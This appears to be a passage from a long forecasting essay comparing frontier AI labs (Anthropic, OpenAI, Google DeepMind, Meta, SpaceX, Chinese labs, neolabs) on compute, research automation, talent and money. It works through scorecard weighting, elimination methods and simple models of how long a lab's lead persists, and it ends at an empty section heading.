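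Anthropic is ahead in more recent figures. In late November 2026, Parekh put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Those totals cover future years and do not show how many chips either lab can use today.

Epoch AI independently estimates the capacity of data centres by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images and reading building permits and regulatory filings, as PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* explained in January 2026. It put Meta's Prometheus at 691 megawatts. Epoch is 80% confident that a site's true capacity is between 66% and 150% of its estimate, or about 460 to 1,040 megawatts for Prometheus. The 13 sites it had mapped held only around 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025.

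Epoch's researchers acknowledge that even a perfect map of data centres would not show who uses each one. SpaceX leases some of its computing power to Anthropic, and Anthropic has a deal for Google's own AI chips. A count by owner would credit those machines to Anthropic's competitors.

In early 2025, an online commenter proposed a rule for how much an advantage in computing power matters: a 100-fold advantage is crucial, a 10-fold advantage matters as much as technical brilliance, and a 3-fold advantage does not matter. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 was only 1.4-fold, so the rule correctly predicts that it would not put one lab ahead of the other.

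Heffernan describes an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese labs. That advantage alone would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the actual lead is about six and a half months.

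The table extends this result to other ratios, using the simplifying assumption that each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to a lead.

| Advantage in computing power | Implied lead without distillation | Implied lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 3-fold | 5 months | 2.6 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 5 months |
| 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
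| 100-fold | 22 months | 11 months |

By this estimate, the commenter was right that a 100-fold advantage is very hard to overcome and that a 10-fold one is large but not decisive. But the claim that a 3-fold advantage does not matter looks wrong for a close race, because even with distillation, a 3-fold advantage is worth more than the seven weeks that the median model stays on top of Epoch's index.

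A lab can also waste its advantage. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend enough to develop a cutting-edge model, and judged that three of them had little to show for it. It saw no obvious reason to expect Meta ever to produce such a model. By September, Meta was third on Artificial Analysis's index. Google was then below Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far less computing power, but two months later it had overtaken both. Computing power seems to give a lab repeated chances to catch up without guaranteeing it the lead at any particular time.

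The most useful figure would be how much computing power each lab devotes to developing new models, because the rest serves customers. Anthropic has released a small part of this information. In one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The total used for research cannot be calculated from that percentage.

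### Research automation

Research automation, the use of AI to do AI research and engineering, may matter more than the current quality of a lab's public models because it affects how fast the lab improves. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a paper from Anthropic, proposes that labs publish how much of this work AI does. Anthropic graded its own work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Around 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

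OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for self-improvement, which it compares to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer (Basu, 2026, *AI's great divergence*). This threshold describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's 26% describes how its staff work, so the two measures can't be used to rank the labs. We also can't tell from the threshold when OpenAI's unreleased models reached it. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

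Explanations of the two labs' recent progress also differ. METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration. Pachocki attributed the steep improvement in OpenAI's log-perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. Automation played a smaller part, he said, though AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. This suggests that Anthropic has gained more from automation, although Pachocki was discussing only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while METR looked at the finished models' test scores.

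*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), from Redwood Research, compared the labs as they stood at the start of April. Redwood is an AI safety nonprofit that has done joint research with Anthropic. The author guessed that AI was speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's internal models seemed better for engineering, and its staff seemed to have adapted better to using them. Google's models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents. The author added that Google's speed-up could be much larger if its researchers were mostly using Anthropic's models through a deal over computing power.

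A reader objected that OpenAI's coding models were smarter and better at hard engineering, mathematics and algorithms, whereas Claude's strength was working for longer without stopping. That makes Claude useful for routine jobs, but the reader thought OpenAI's models would do more for frontier research. Another reader agreed, saying GPT-5.4 was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at catching bugs and designing systems. But this reader also said OpenAI's models gave up far more often, perhaps because OpenAI had penalised long answers in training.

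The two sides were partly discussing different things, since the readers had used public models while Redwood Research was guessing about internal ones and how well each company used them. They also disagreed about what limits research. The objection is strong if labs mainly need hard problems solved, but weaker if they need thousands of experiments set up, run and repaired, because a model that keeps working is then more useful. Research involves both, and no outsider has measured how much of each either company does.

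Later evidence slightly favours Redwood's ranking. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on the FrontierSWE programming test in November, and Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra misjudges what people want, which would make it harder to trust with a long project. But no evaluator has studied OpenAI the way METR studied Anthropic. Redwood probably ranks Google too low now, since Gemini 4 Carbon was only about four percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE.

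In April, Redwood estimated that AI made engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Redwood explained that the effect on progress was smaller because engineering is only part of the work and labs also need computing power for experiments. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was far higher. It may exaggerate the improvement because the test index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

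Lab staff claim even larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of the company's staff survey in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

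Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. If that is right, METR's estimate is more consistent with a productivity gain of about 5x than one of 12x.

The amount of code a lab produces is also a poor measure. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for ideas they would once have dropped. A reader of an analysis by METR researcher Kwa noticed this at work, where they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

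Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the decision to keep METR's evidence secret, writing that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, part of Anthropic's advantage consists of methods that a rival could copy if they leaked.

### Researchers

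Researchers decide which experiments are worth running, and those who move between labs take knowledge with them. Anthropic has gained prominent researchers, including Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence until 2024. OpenAI also lost Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who founded their own neolabs.

Anthropic has also had departures. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon's resignation was prominent enough to increase public anxiety about AI. Coxon resigned in protest, so the departure may be better evidence about morale at Anthropic than about the company's technical strength. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, recently joined OpenAI's board, which gives Christiano influence over the company but does not add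 to its research staff. Second Thoughts blamed Meta's weak results up to May partly on turnover among its AI leaders.

A lab's famous researchers are a small and biased sample of its staff. Its progress may depend on a few dozen people whom outsiders have never heard of, and reporters who notice a founder leaving don't notice a team working well. Anthropic showed METR better data, its headcount and its own view of which staff were responsible for its progress, but neither is public. Without similar data for every lab, news about hiring should change a forecast only slightly unless a large part of a team moves at once.

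### Money and data

Money matters mainly because it buys computing power and pays researchers. At the start of April 2026, Redwood put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of around $55 billion. In May, Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026). By late November, Parekh's figures for the two companies added up to an annual rate of about $151 billion, with Anthropic ahead.

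Revenue is still an uncertain guide, because a lab has to use some of its computers to earn it. A company that sells more could have less computing power left for research, at least until new data centres open. Investors can also fund a lab with no product, as they have done for Safe Superintelligence, and Google and Meta can pay for AI from their other businesses. Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would together spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Its figure for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance was about $102 billion, according to Heffernan. Spending plans can shrink, though. In the spring, OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, less than half of what it had first promised.

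Proprietary data is the hardest of these resources to compare. Google has YouTube and its search engine, Meta has its social networks, and SpaceX has the posts on X. Anthropic and OpenAI have records of people and AI agents doing programming and office work, which may be more useful for training a system to do research. No lab has published how much its private data improves its models. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Distillation weakens the advantage of private data, because a rival can learn from a model's answers without seeing its training data.

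### The labs side by side

In this table, "measured" means a test result or a figure a company has reported about itself, "estimated" means someone has inferred the value, and "unknown" means no reliable public figure is available. Ranks are from Artificial Analysis's index.

| Lab | Public models | Unreleased models | Computing power | Research automation | Researchers | Money and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
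| Anthropic | Measured: first in November, with 65 points | Measured: three models, with most details secret | Estimated: 1.4 GW in 2025 | Measured: Claude leads 26% of the work. Estimated: models improving about twice as fast | Unknown, except for prominent moves | Measured: revenue of $81 billion a year. Data unknown |
| OpenAI | Measured: tied with Anthropic on Epoch's index | Measured: log-perplexity of about 0.73 | Measured: 1.9 GW in 2025 | Measured: "High" threshold. Speed-up unknown | Unknown, except for prominent moves | Estimated: revenue of about $70 billion a year. Data unknown |
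| Google DeepMind | Measured: seventh in September, briefly first in November | Unknown | Unknown in total | Estimated: well behind OpenAI in April | Unknown | Parent company's profits measured. Data unknown |
| Meta | Measured: third in September | Unknown | Estimated: 691 MW at Prometheus, total unknown | Unknown | Unknown, except for turnover among leaders | Parent company's profits measured. Data unknown |
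| SpaceX | Measured: fourth in September | Unknown | Unknown after leasing to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese labs | Measured: Moonshot fifth and Z.ai sixth in September | Unknown | Estimated: a sixteenth of the American total for training | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: $102 billion of investment by four companies. Data unknown |
| Neolabs | Measured for Thinking Machines Lab. Safe Superintelligence has no product to test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Founders known, teams mostly unknown | Estimated: $23 billion raised by 29 companies. Data unknown |

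## Combining the evidence into one pick

No lab leads on every factor that might matter, so a forecaster has to weigh one lab's strengths against another's. In 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked labs on several factors and combined the ranks, while Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, crossed labs off a list until two remained.

### FutureSearch's scorecard

In January 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* asked which lab would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. This is a proxy question, one that can be settled soon and stands in for one that cannot. The author, who had spent years making forecasts at Google, ranked five labs from 1 (best) to 5 on five factors.

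| Lab | Model quality | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google came first on data because of its search engine, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and first on computing power because it designs its own chips and doesn't rely on another company's cloud. Anthropic came last on both but led on talent, which the author attributed to its mission and low staff turnover, and on research automation, because its coding tool Claude Code was already making its staff more productive.

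Google had the best average, but the author picked Anthropic, explaining that talent and research automation deserved more weight. FutureSearch did not say how much more. The ranks imply a minimum, though. Give those two factors a weight of *w* and the other three a weight of 1, and add up each lab's ranks, so that the lowest total wins:

- Anthropic: 1 + 5 + 5 + *w*(1 + 1) = 11 + 2*w*
- Google: 2 + 1 + 1 + *w*(3 + 3) = 4 + 6*w*
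- OpenAI: 3 + 3 + 4 + *w*(2 + 2) = 10 + 4*w*

Anthropic beats Google only if its total, 11 + 2*w*, is lower than Google's, 4 + 6*w*, which requires *w* to exceed 1.75. Talent and research automation then make up at least 54% of the total weight, compared with 40% when all five factors count equally. The author also gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place". Those two tie at *w* = 3, with 22 each to Anthropic's 17.

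Someone who accepts all 25 ranks but thinks *w* should be 1.5 would pick Google, by 13 to 14. The pick depends on a belief about which inputs matter. FutureSearch believed that the lab with the best loop of AI speeding up AI research would win the race. That belief is easier to defend for superintelligence than for the end of 2026, because the loop has longer to work. FutureSearch did not expect full automation soon. In April 2026, it moved its median date for an AI that could do any coding task as well as a lab's best engineer, only faster and cheaper, from 2032 to 2031, according to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

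The author had another reason to discount Google's advantages. Anthropic seemed to have the best models despite having the least data, which the author took as "pretty strong evidence that data matters less than people think". If data is left out and the other four factors count equally, Anthropic wins without any extra weight on talent, with a total of 8 to Google's 9 (lower is better). But for Anthropic to win with data included, data would have to count for less than a quarter as much as each other factor, and one lab's success is weak evidence for discounting it that much. Anthropic's researchers may have made up for a real shortage of data, in which case more data would still help its rivals.

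Computing power is harder to discount. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the computing power used in training, and concluded that no company was likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. That seems to favour Google, but the percentage is so high largely because frontier training runs grew about 5,000-fold over the period, and labs competing at the same time differ much less. They found that ten times as much computing power raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.4-fold advantage over Anthropic in 2025 would raise a test score from 50% to about 53%, assuming the labs trained their models in proportion to their capacity. Efficiency varied far more than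 1.4-fold among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

### What the ranks leave out

Ranks do not show how big the gaps between labs are. FutureSearch described Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied on model quality but ranked them first, second and third. If all three get a rank of 2 instead, Anthropic needs *w* to exceed 2 rather than 1.75.

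The scorecard also counts some evidence twice. Each of the five labs has the same rank on talent as on research automation, so the second column only adds weight to the first. If the two were a single factor, it would need 3.5 times the weight of each of the others for Anthropic to win. Model quality also overlaps with the other factors, because it partly results from a lab's talent, data and computing power.

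Weighted rankings can also keep a consistently good lab from ever being the pick. No choice of weights puts OpenAI alone in first place, because its rank on every factor is equal to or worse than the average of Anthropic's and Google's. If the weights put OpenAI ahead of one of them, the other is at least level with it. This result comes from the arithmetic and is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could build superintelligence first.

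Adding up scores assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Suppose Lab A scores 9 out of 10 for researchers and 1 for computing power, while Lab B scores 5 for both. Their totals are equal, but if researchers can make progress only by running large experiments, only Lab B will be able to make progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If the elasticity is above 1, a lab can largely replace one with the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits the lab's progress. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a lab could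 run, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra research labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Both estimates are uncertain because the data covered only 27 lab-years and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab's research computing was a third of its training computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later economic model, still lists computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck and leaves the question to future research. If computing power is a bottleneck, a forecaster should judge a lab more by its worst input than by its average, and Anthropic's last place on computing power would have been a serious weakness.

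Yet that rank could change quickly, because labs can trade computing power. FutureSearch placed xAI second on computing power in January and called its expansion the one to watch. By May, xAI could not make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic, according to Second Thoughts. A lab with popular models can spend its revenue on chips, including those of a less successful rival.

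The scorecard's result also depends on which losing labs it includes. If we remove Meta and xAI and keep the other three labs in the same order on each factor, the equally weighted totals become 9 for Anthropic, 10 for Google and 11 for OpenAI. Anthropic then wins without extra weight on any factor, because its last places on data and computing power add less to its total when only two labs are ahead of it. A forecaster who uses ranks should therefore decide which labs are serious candidates before ranking any of them.

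### Newman's elimination

Newman combined the evidence into one pick in May 2026, starting with the five companies that could afford a cutting-edge model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Newman then dropped Google, Meta and xAI, judging that they got too little for their money. Meta had suffered from dysfunction and leadership changes, while xAI kept losing important staff and had a huge spare data centre.

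Newman called Google the most surprising failure. In an informal survey of preferred AI coding tools, fewer than 1% of respondents chose Gemini, although Newman warned that the audience might lean towards Anthropic. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to their own company's tools, and several had reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. Newman thought coding tools might be the most important technology right now because they made so much money and sped up AI research.

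Newman left out the Chinese labs because they were about eight months behind, short of chips and partly dependent on copying American models. That left OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had looked stronger over the winter, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly caught up with Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic was having frequent outages. Newman judged the contest "too close to call" and picked neither.

Several of the exclusions soon looked doubtful. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that six labs had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-July, up from two in early June. Anthropic led with 60, followed by OpenAI with 59, Moonshot AI with 57, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) with 54, and Meta and China's Z.ai with 51 each. The labs Newman had dropped were still behind, as the argument implied, but they were close enough that one good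 model could put them in front. Newman's objection that Chinese models do better on tests than in real use still applied to Moonshot.

Google was not among the six, and for months the news supported Newman's decision to drop it. In June, two of its best-known researchers announced within 48 hours of each other that they were leaving: Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that current and former employees routinely called the lab bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. At the start of September, Google's best model was tenth on the index, and the company had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

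Google then recovered within two months. It showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026) and announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Carbon took first place on a revised version of the index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Anthropic retook first place in November.

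Newman could have predicted this, and partly did, warning in the essay that it would be unwise to count Google out, given its profits, researchers and enormous supply of chips. Google's last two flagship models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had both entered the index in first place, the second only three months before the essay. By April, Google had also formed a team to improve its coding models, with co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. Newman's view of coding was better supported, since Gemini 4 Carbon still trailed Claude there.

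Newman excluded Google for using its resources badly, but a company can fix that with one successful training run. A chip shortage lasts longer, so the case for excluding the Chinese labs is stronger, even though Moonshot was ahead of Google in July.

### Turning either method into probabilities

Giving an unlikely lab a small probability is safer than crossing it off. Crossing it off sets its probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise a zero, because updating a probability means multiplying it. Leaving a lab off the list has the same effect. Moonshot was on neither FutureSearch's list of five nor Newman's, and it had the third-best lab score in July.

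How much probability to reserve for newcomers depends on when superintelligence arrives. In August 2026, FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* estimated when each of six neolabs would first have a frontier model, roughly one in the world's top five. Safe Superintelligence had the earliest median, April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. The medians for Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab were less than a year later, and those for the other three fell between 2036 and 2039. The author expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious".

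Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence, if anyone builds it, has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030. The forecaster gives newcomers a 2% chance of being first if it arrives by then and a 15% chance if it arrives later. Newcomers' overall chance is then 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 15%, or about 7%. If the Chinese labs get another 8%, that leaves 85% for the five companies on FutureSearch's scorecard.

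To divide that 85% among the labs, the forecaster needs a rule for turning each lab's weighted average rank into a chance. A simple rule is to halve the chance for every extra place in the rank, then scale the results to add up to 85%. The table applies this rule to the January ranks.

| Candidate | Equal weights (*w* = 1) | Talent and automation count triple (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20% | 30% |
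| Google | 30% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 21% |
| Meta | 10% | 8% |
| xAI | 8% | 5% |
| Chinese labs and newcomers | 15% | 15% |

A forecaster who is 60% confident in the right-hand column and 40% in the left can average the two using those weights. This gives Anthropic 26% and Google 24%, so Anthropic is still the pick, by a narrow margin. The halving rule is also a choice. If each extra place cut a lab's chance to a quarter instead of to half, Anthropic's 30% would become 42%. The lead on Epoch AI's index changes often, which favours halving.

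For elimination, the forecaster can ask how likely each excluded lab is to become a serious contender, and how likely it would then be to win. FutureSearch used the same kind of multiplication in August 2026 to estimate whether Gemini 4 would reach the top five of the Artificial Analysis index by the end of 2027. It put the chance of a general release in time at about 90% and the chance of a top-five place after that at 72%, which gives 65%, and then trimmed the result to 64% to fit its other forecasts. Here is the same approach for superintelligence, with invented numbers:

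| Candidate | Becomes a serious contender | Wins if it does | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Meta | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| SpaceX | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Chinese labs | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Newcomers | – | – | 7% |

These add up to 38%, which leaves 62% for OpenAI and Anthropic, or 31% each if they really are too close to call. Newman could also be wrong to exclude Google, Meta and SpaceX, and wrong about all three for the same reason. If computing power matters more than Newman thought, all three have a better chance, and a forecaster who takes that possibility seriously should raise their probabilities.

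To break the tie, the forecaster can go back to the scorecard. In FutureSearch's January ranks, Anthropic led OpenAI on model quality, talent and research automation, but trailed it on data and computing power. If that justifies moving two percentage points from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic becomes the pick at 33%, with OpenAI at 29%.

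## Estimating whether the current leader will stay ahead

The figures of 33% for Anthropic and 29% for OpenAI reflect how the two labs looked during 2026. The lab in front today may fall behind before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Who has seemed to lead since 2016

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. For the rest of the decade, most people who followed the field would have named DeepMind as the leader. The evidence was its record at games and, later, at predicting the shapes of proteins, but the systems behind that record could not write text.

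OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could learn new tasks from a few examples, and it convinced some researchers that ever larger language models might lead to AGI. Opinion stayed divided until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Newman wrote in Second Thoughts that Google had invented the key technologies behind ChatGPT but was still surprised by it. Newman credits OpenAI with three years of mostly unchallenged leadership after ChatGPT's release.

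Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it immediately took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. It is doubtful whether Google's result counts as a change of leader, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of Gemini 3, and Newman does not include Google among the labs that have led. According to Newman, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the areas that mattered.

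The case for Anthropic was mostly about coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Kokotajlo had just moved his median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

OpenAI had roughly caught up by May, and since then no lab has held a lead that everyone accepts. In September, the newsletter writer Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Within two months, Google topped Artificial Analysis's index. In *AI #197*, published in early December, Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

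How often the lead changes depends on what counts as a change. If changes come at a constant average rate, as assumed in the table, the chance of none in a year is e^(−r), where r is the average number of changes per year.

| What counts | Changes | Period | Chance of no change in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind to OpenAI, to Google, to Anthropic, to a near tie | 4 | March 2016 to December 2026 | 69% |
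| Newman's version, without Google or the tie | 2 | March 2016 to December 2026 | 83% |
| Only the changes since Gemini 3 | 3 | November 2025 to December 2026 | 6% |

The base rate could be anywhere from 6% to 83%, which is too wide a range to be much help. The last row exaggerates the turnover because its period begins with a change. The first two rows may understate it, since far more money and many more labs are in the race now than in 2016. The dates of the changes also depend on judgment. Someone impressed by GPT-3 would say that OpenAI took the lead in 2020, while someone who paid attention only after ChatGPT would say late 2022.

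A deeper problem is that observers changed their criteria along with their favourite. They judged DeepMind on games and science, OpenAI on language and popularity, and Anthropic on coding. DeepMind stopped being the favourite without becoming worse at Go. So the record may partly show how often people change their minds about which skill leads to superintelligence, and they could do so again.

### A simple model of a lead

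Suppose a lab is L months ahead of its only rival. Good and bad training runs, resignations and new data centres then push the gap in one direction or the other. If these shocks are independent and average out to zero, the gap spreads out with the square root of time: when s is the typical change over one year, the typical change over t years is s√t. The chance that the original leader is still ahead is then

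P(ahead after t years) = Φ(L / (s√t))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With a lead of three months and a yearly spread of four months, the current leader has a Φ(0.75), or 77%, chance of being ahead after one year, 70% after two and 65% after four. If superintelligence is a fixed level on the same capability scale, the first lab to reach it will be the one ahead at that time, so the current leader has these same chances of being first if superintelligence arrives in one, two or four years.

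Both inputs are illustrative, though one episode gives a rough check on s. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. By mid-July, OpenAI was one point behind on Artificial Analysis's index. If a three-month lead nearly disappeared in about half a year, the implied spread s is 3/√0.5, or about four months. But the half-year was unusually eventful, and Anthropic chose to give up some of the lead, so four months may be too high for ordinary times.

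Three months may overstate the lead of whichever lab a forecaster puts first in December 2026. The best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI are level on Epoch AI's index, and with L = 0 the formula gives 50% at every date. Their unreleased models could be further apart, with either lab ahead. A forecaster can account for this uncertainty by giving the estimate of L a standard error of u months. The chance then becomes Φ(L / √(s²t + u²)), and with u = 3 the 77% falls to 73%.

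The more rivals the leader has, the less likely it is to stay ahead. Suppose each rival is three months behind and the shocks to each lab's progress are independent and equally large. The leader's chance of being ahead of everyone after one year is 77% with one rival, 65% with two and 51% with four. With four rivals, the chance falls to 34% after four years. That is still about twice the chance of any single rival, so the leader remains the best single forecast even though one of the rivals will probably be ahead.

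The model treats a large gap as no more likely to shrink than to grow, which does not fit what people in the industry report. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With s = 4, random drift would typically move two labs a full year apart after nine years, so something seems to be keeping them close. A forecaster can represent this with a rate k at which the gap tends to close. The gap's expected size after t years is then L × e^(−kt), and its variance is s²(1 − e^(−2kt)) / 2k. If k is negative, the gap tends to grow, and grows faster the larger it is.

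| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers catch up (k = 1, the expected gap halves every 8 months) | 66% | 56% | 51% |
| Random drift only (k = 0) | 77% | 70% | 65% |
| The lead feeds on itself (k = −1, the expected gap doubles every 8 months) | 87% | 86% | 86% |

In the first row, today's leader is barely a favourite after two years. In the last row, the race is nearly settled within a year, because whoever leads by then soon gets too far ahead to catch. The forecast depends much more on which row is right than on whether the lead is two months or four.

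### Why a lead might feed on itself

The best-known argument for the last row is that recursive self-improvement most helps the lab that already has the best AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument through a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. By early 2026, these models make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them. The next versions raise that multiplier to two and then three, and it reaches ten in 2027.

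A research speedup from AI widens the leader's advantage only to the extent that it exceeds its rivals' speedups. Suppose the leader starts with an advantage equal to three months of ordinary progress, and ignore growth in computing power. At 1.5 times the ordinary pace, the leader makes 18 months of progress in a year. A rival without AI help makes 12, so the gap grows from three months to nine. But if the rival has slightly weaker AI and works at 1.4 times the ordinary pace, it makes 16.8 months of progress and the gap grows only to 4.2. At that pace, the rival needs three calendar months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader's lead in time is still three months even though its lead in capability has grown.

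Even in *AI 2027*, competitors keep threatening OpenBrain's lead at first. Several match its older public model, so it releases a better one. When they seem to be catching up again, it releases a version that is ten times cheaper. Its Chinese rival stays about six months behind, then steals one of its models.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has already begun. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI was making the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Under the team's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

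But other labs have versions of the loop too. Basu reported that OpenAI said its models had helped the chipmaker AMD fit a year of design progress into less than five months, and that Google said Gemini had cut weeks of chip-layout work to hours. The argument holds only if Anthropic's multiplier is higher than theirs, and outsiders can't tell whether it is without an estimate like METR's for those labs.

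Newman argues that leads in technology tend to persist because early success builds confidence and attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who make the next success more likely. Early success itself depends on good founders, a well-placed product and luck. This argument doesn't depend on automated research. OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing better than everyone else before AI could speed up research much, and Newman thinks they were following this pattern.

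In the summer of 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, and its revenue was running at nearly $4.5 billion a year, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Sixteen months later, its stock-market listing alone raised $81 billion, and its annual revenue rate was about 18 times as high.

But money also flowed to OpenAI, so the pattern helps explain why two labs pulled away from the others, but not which of the two will finish first. Newman expects them to keep overtaking each other. Success can also distract a company. During its three years in front, OpenAI pursued video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network, and Newman thinks this lack of focus helped Anthropic catch up. Google had far more customers and data than either, but Newman thinks its many established products were more of a burden than a help.

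### How followers catch up

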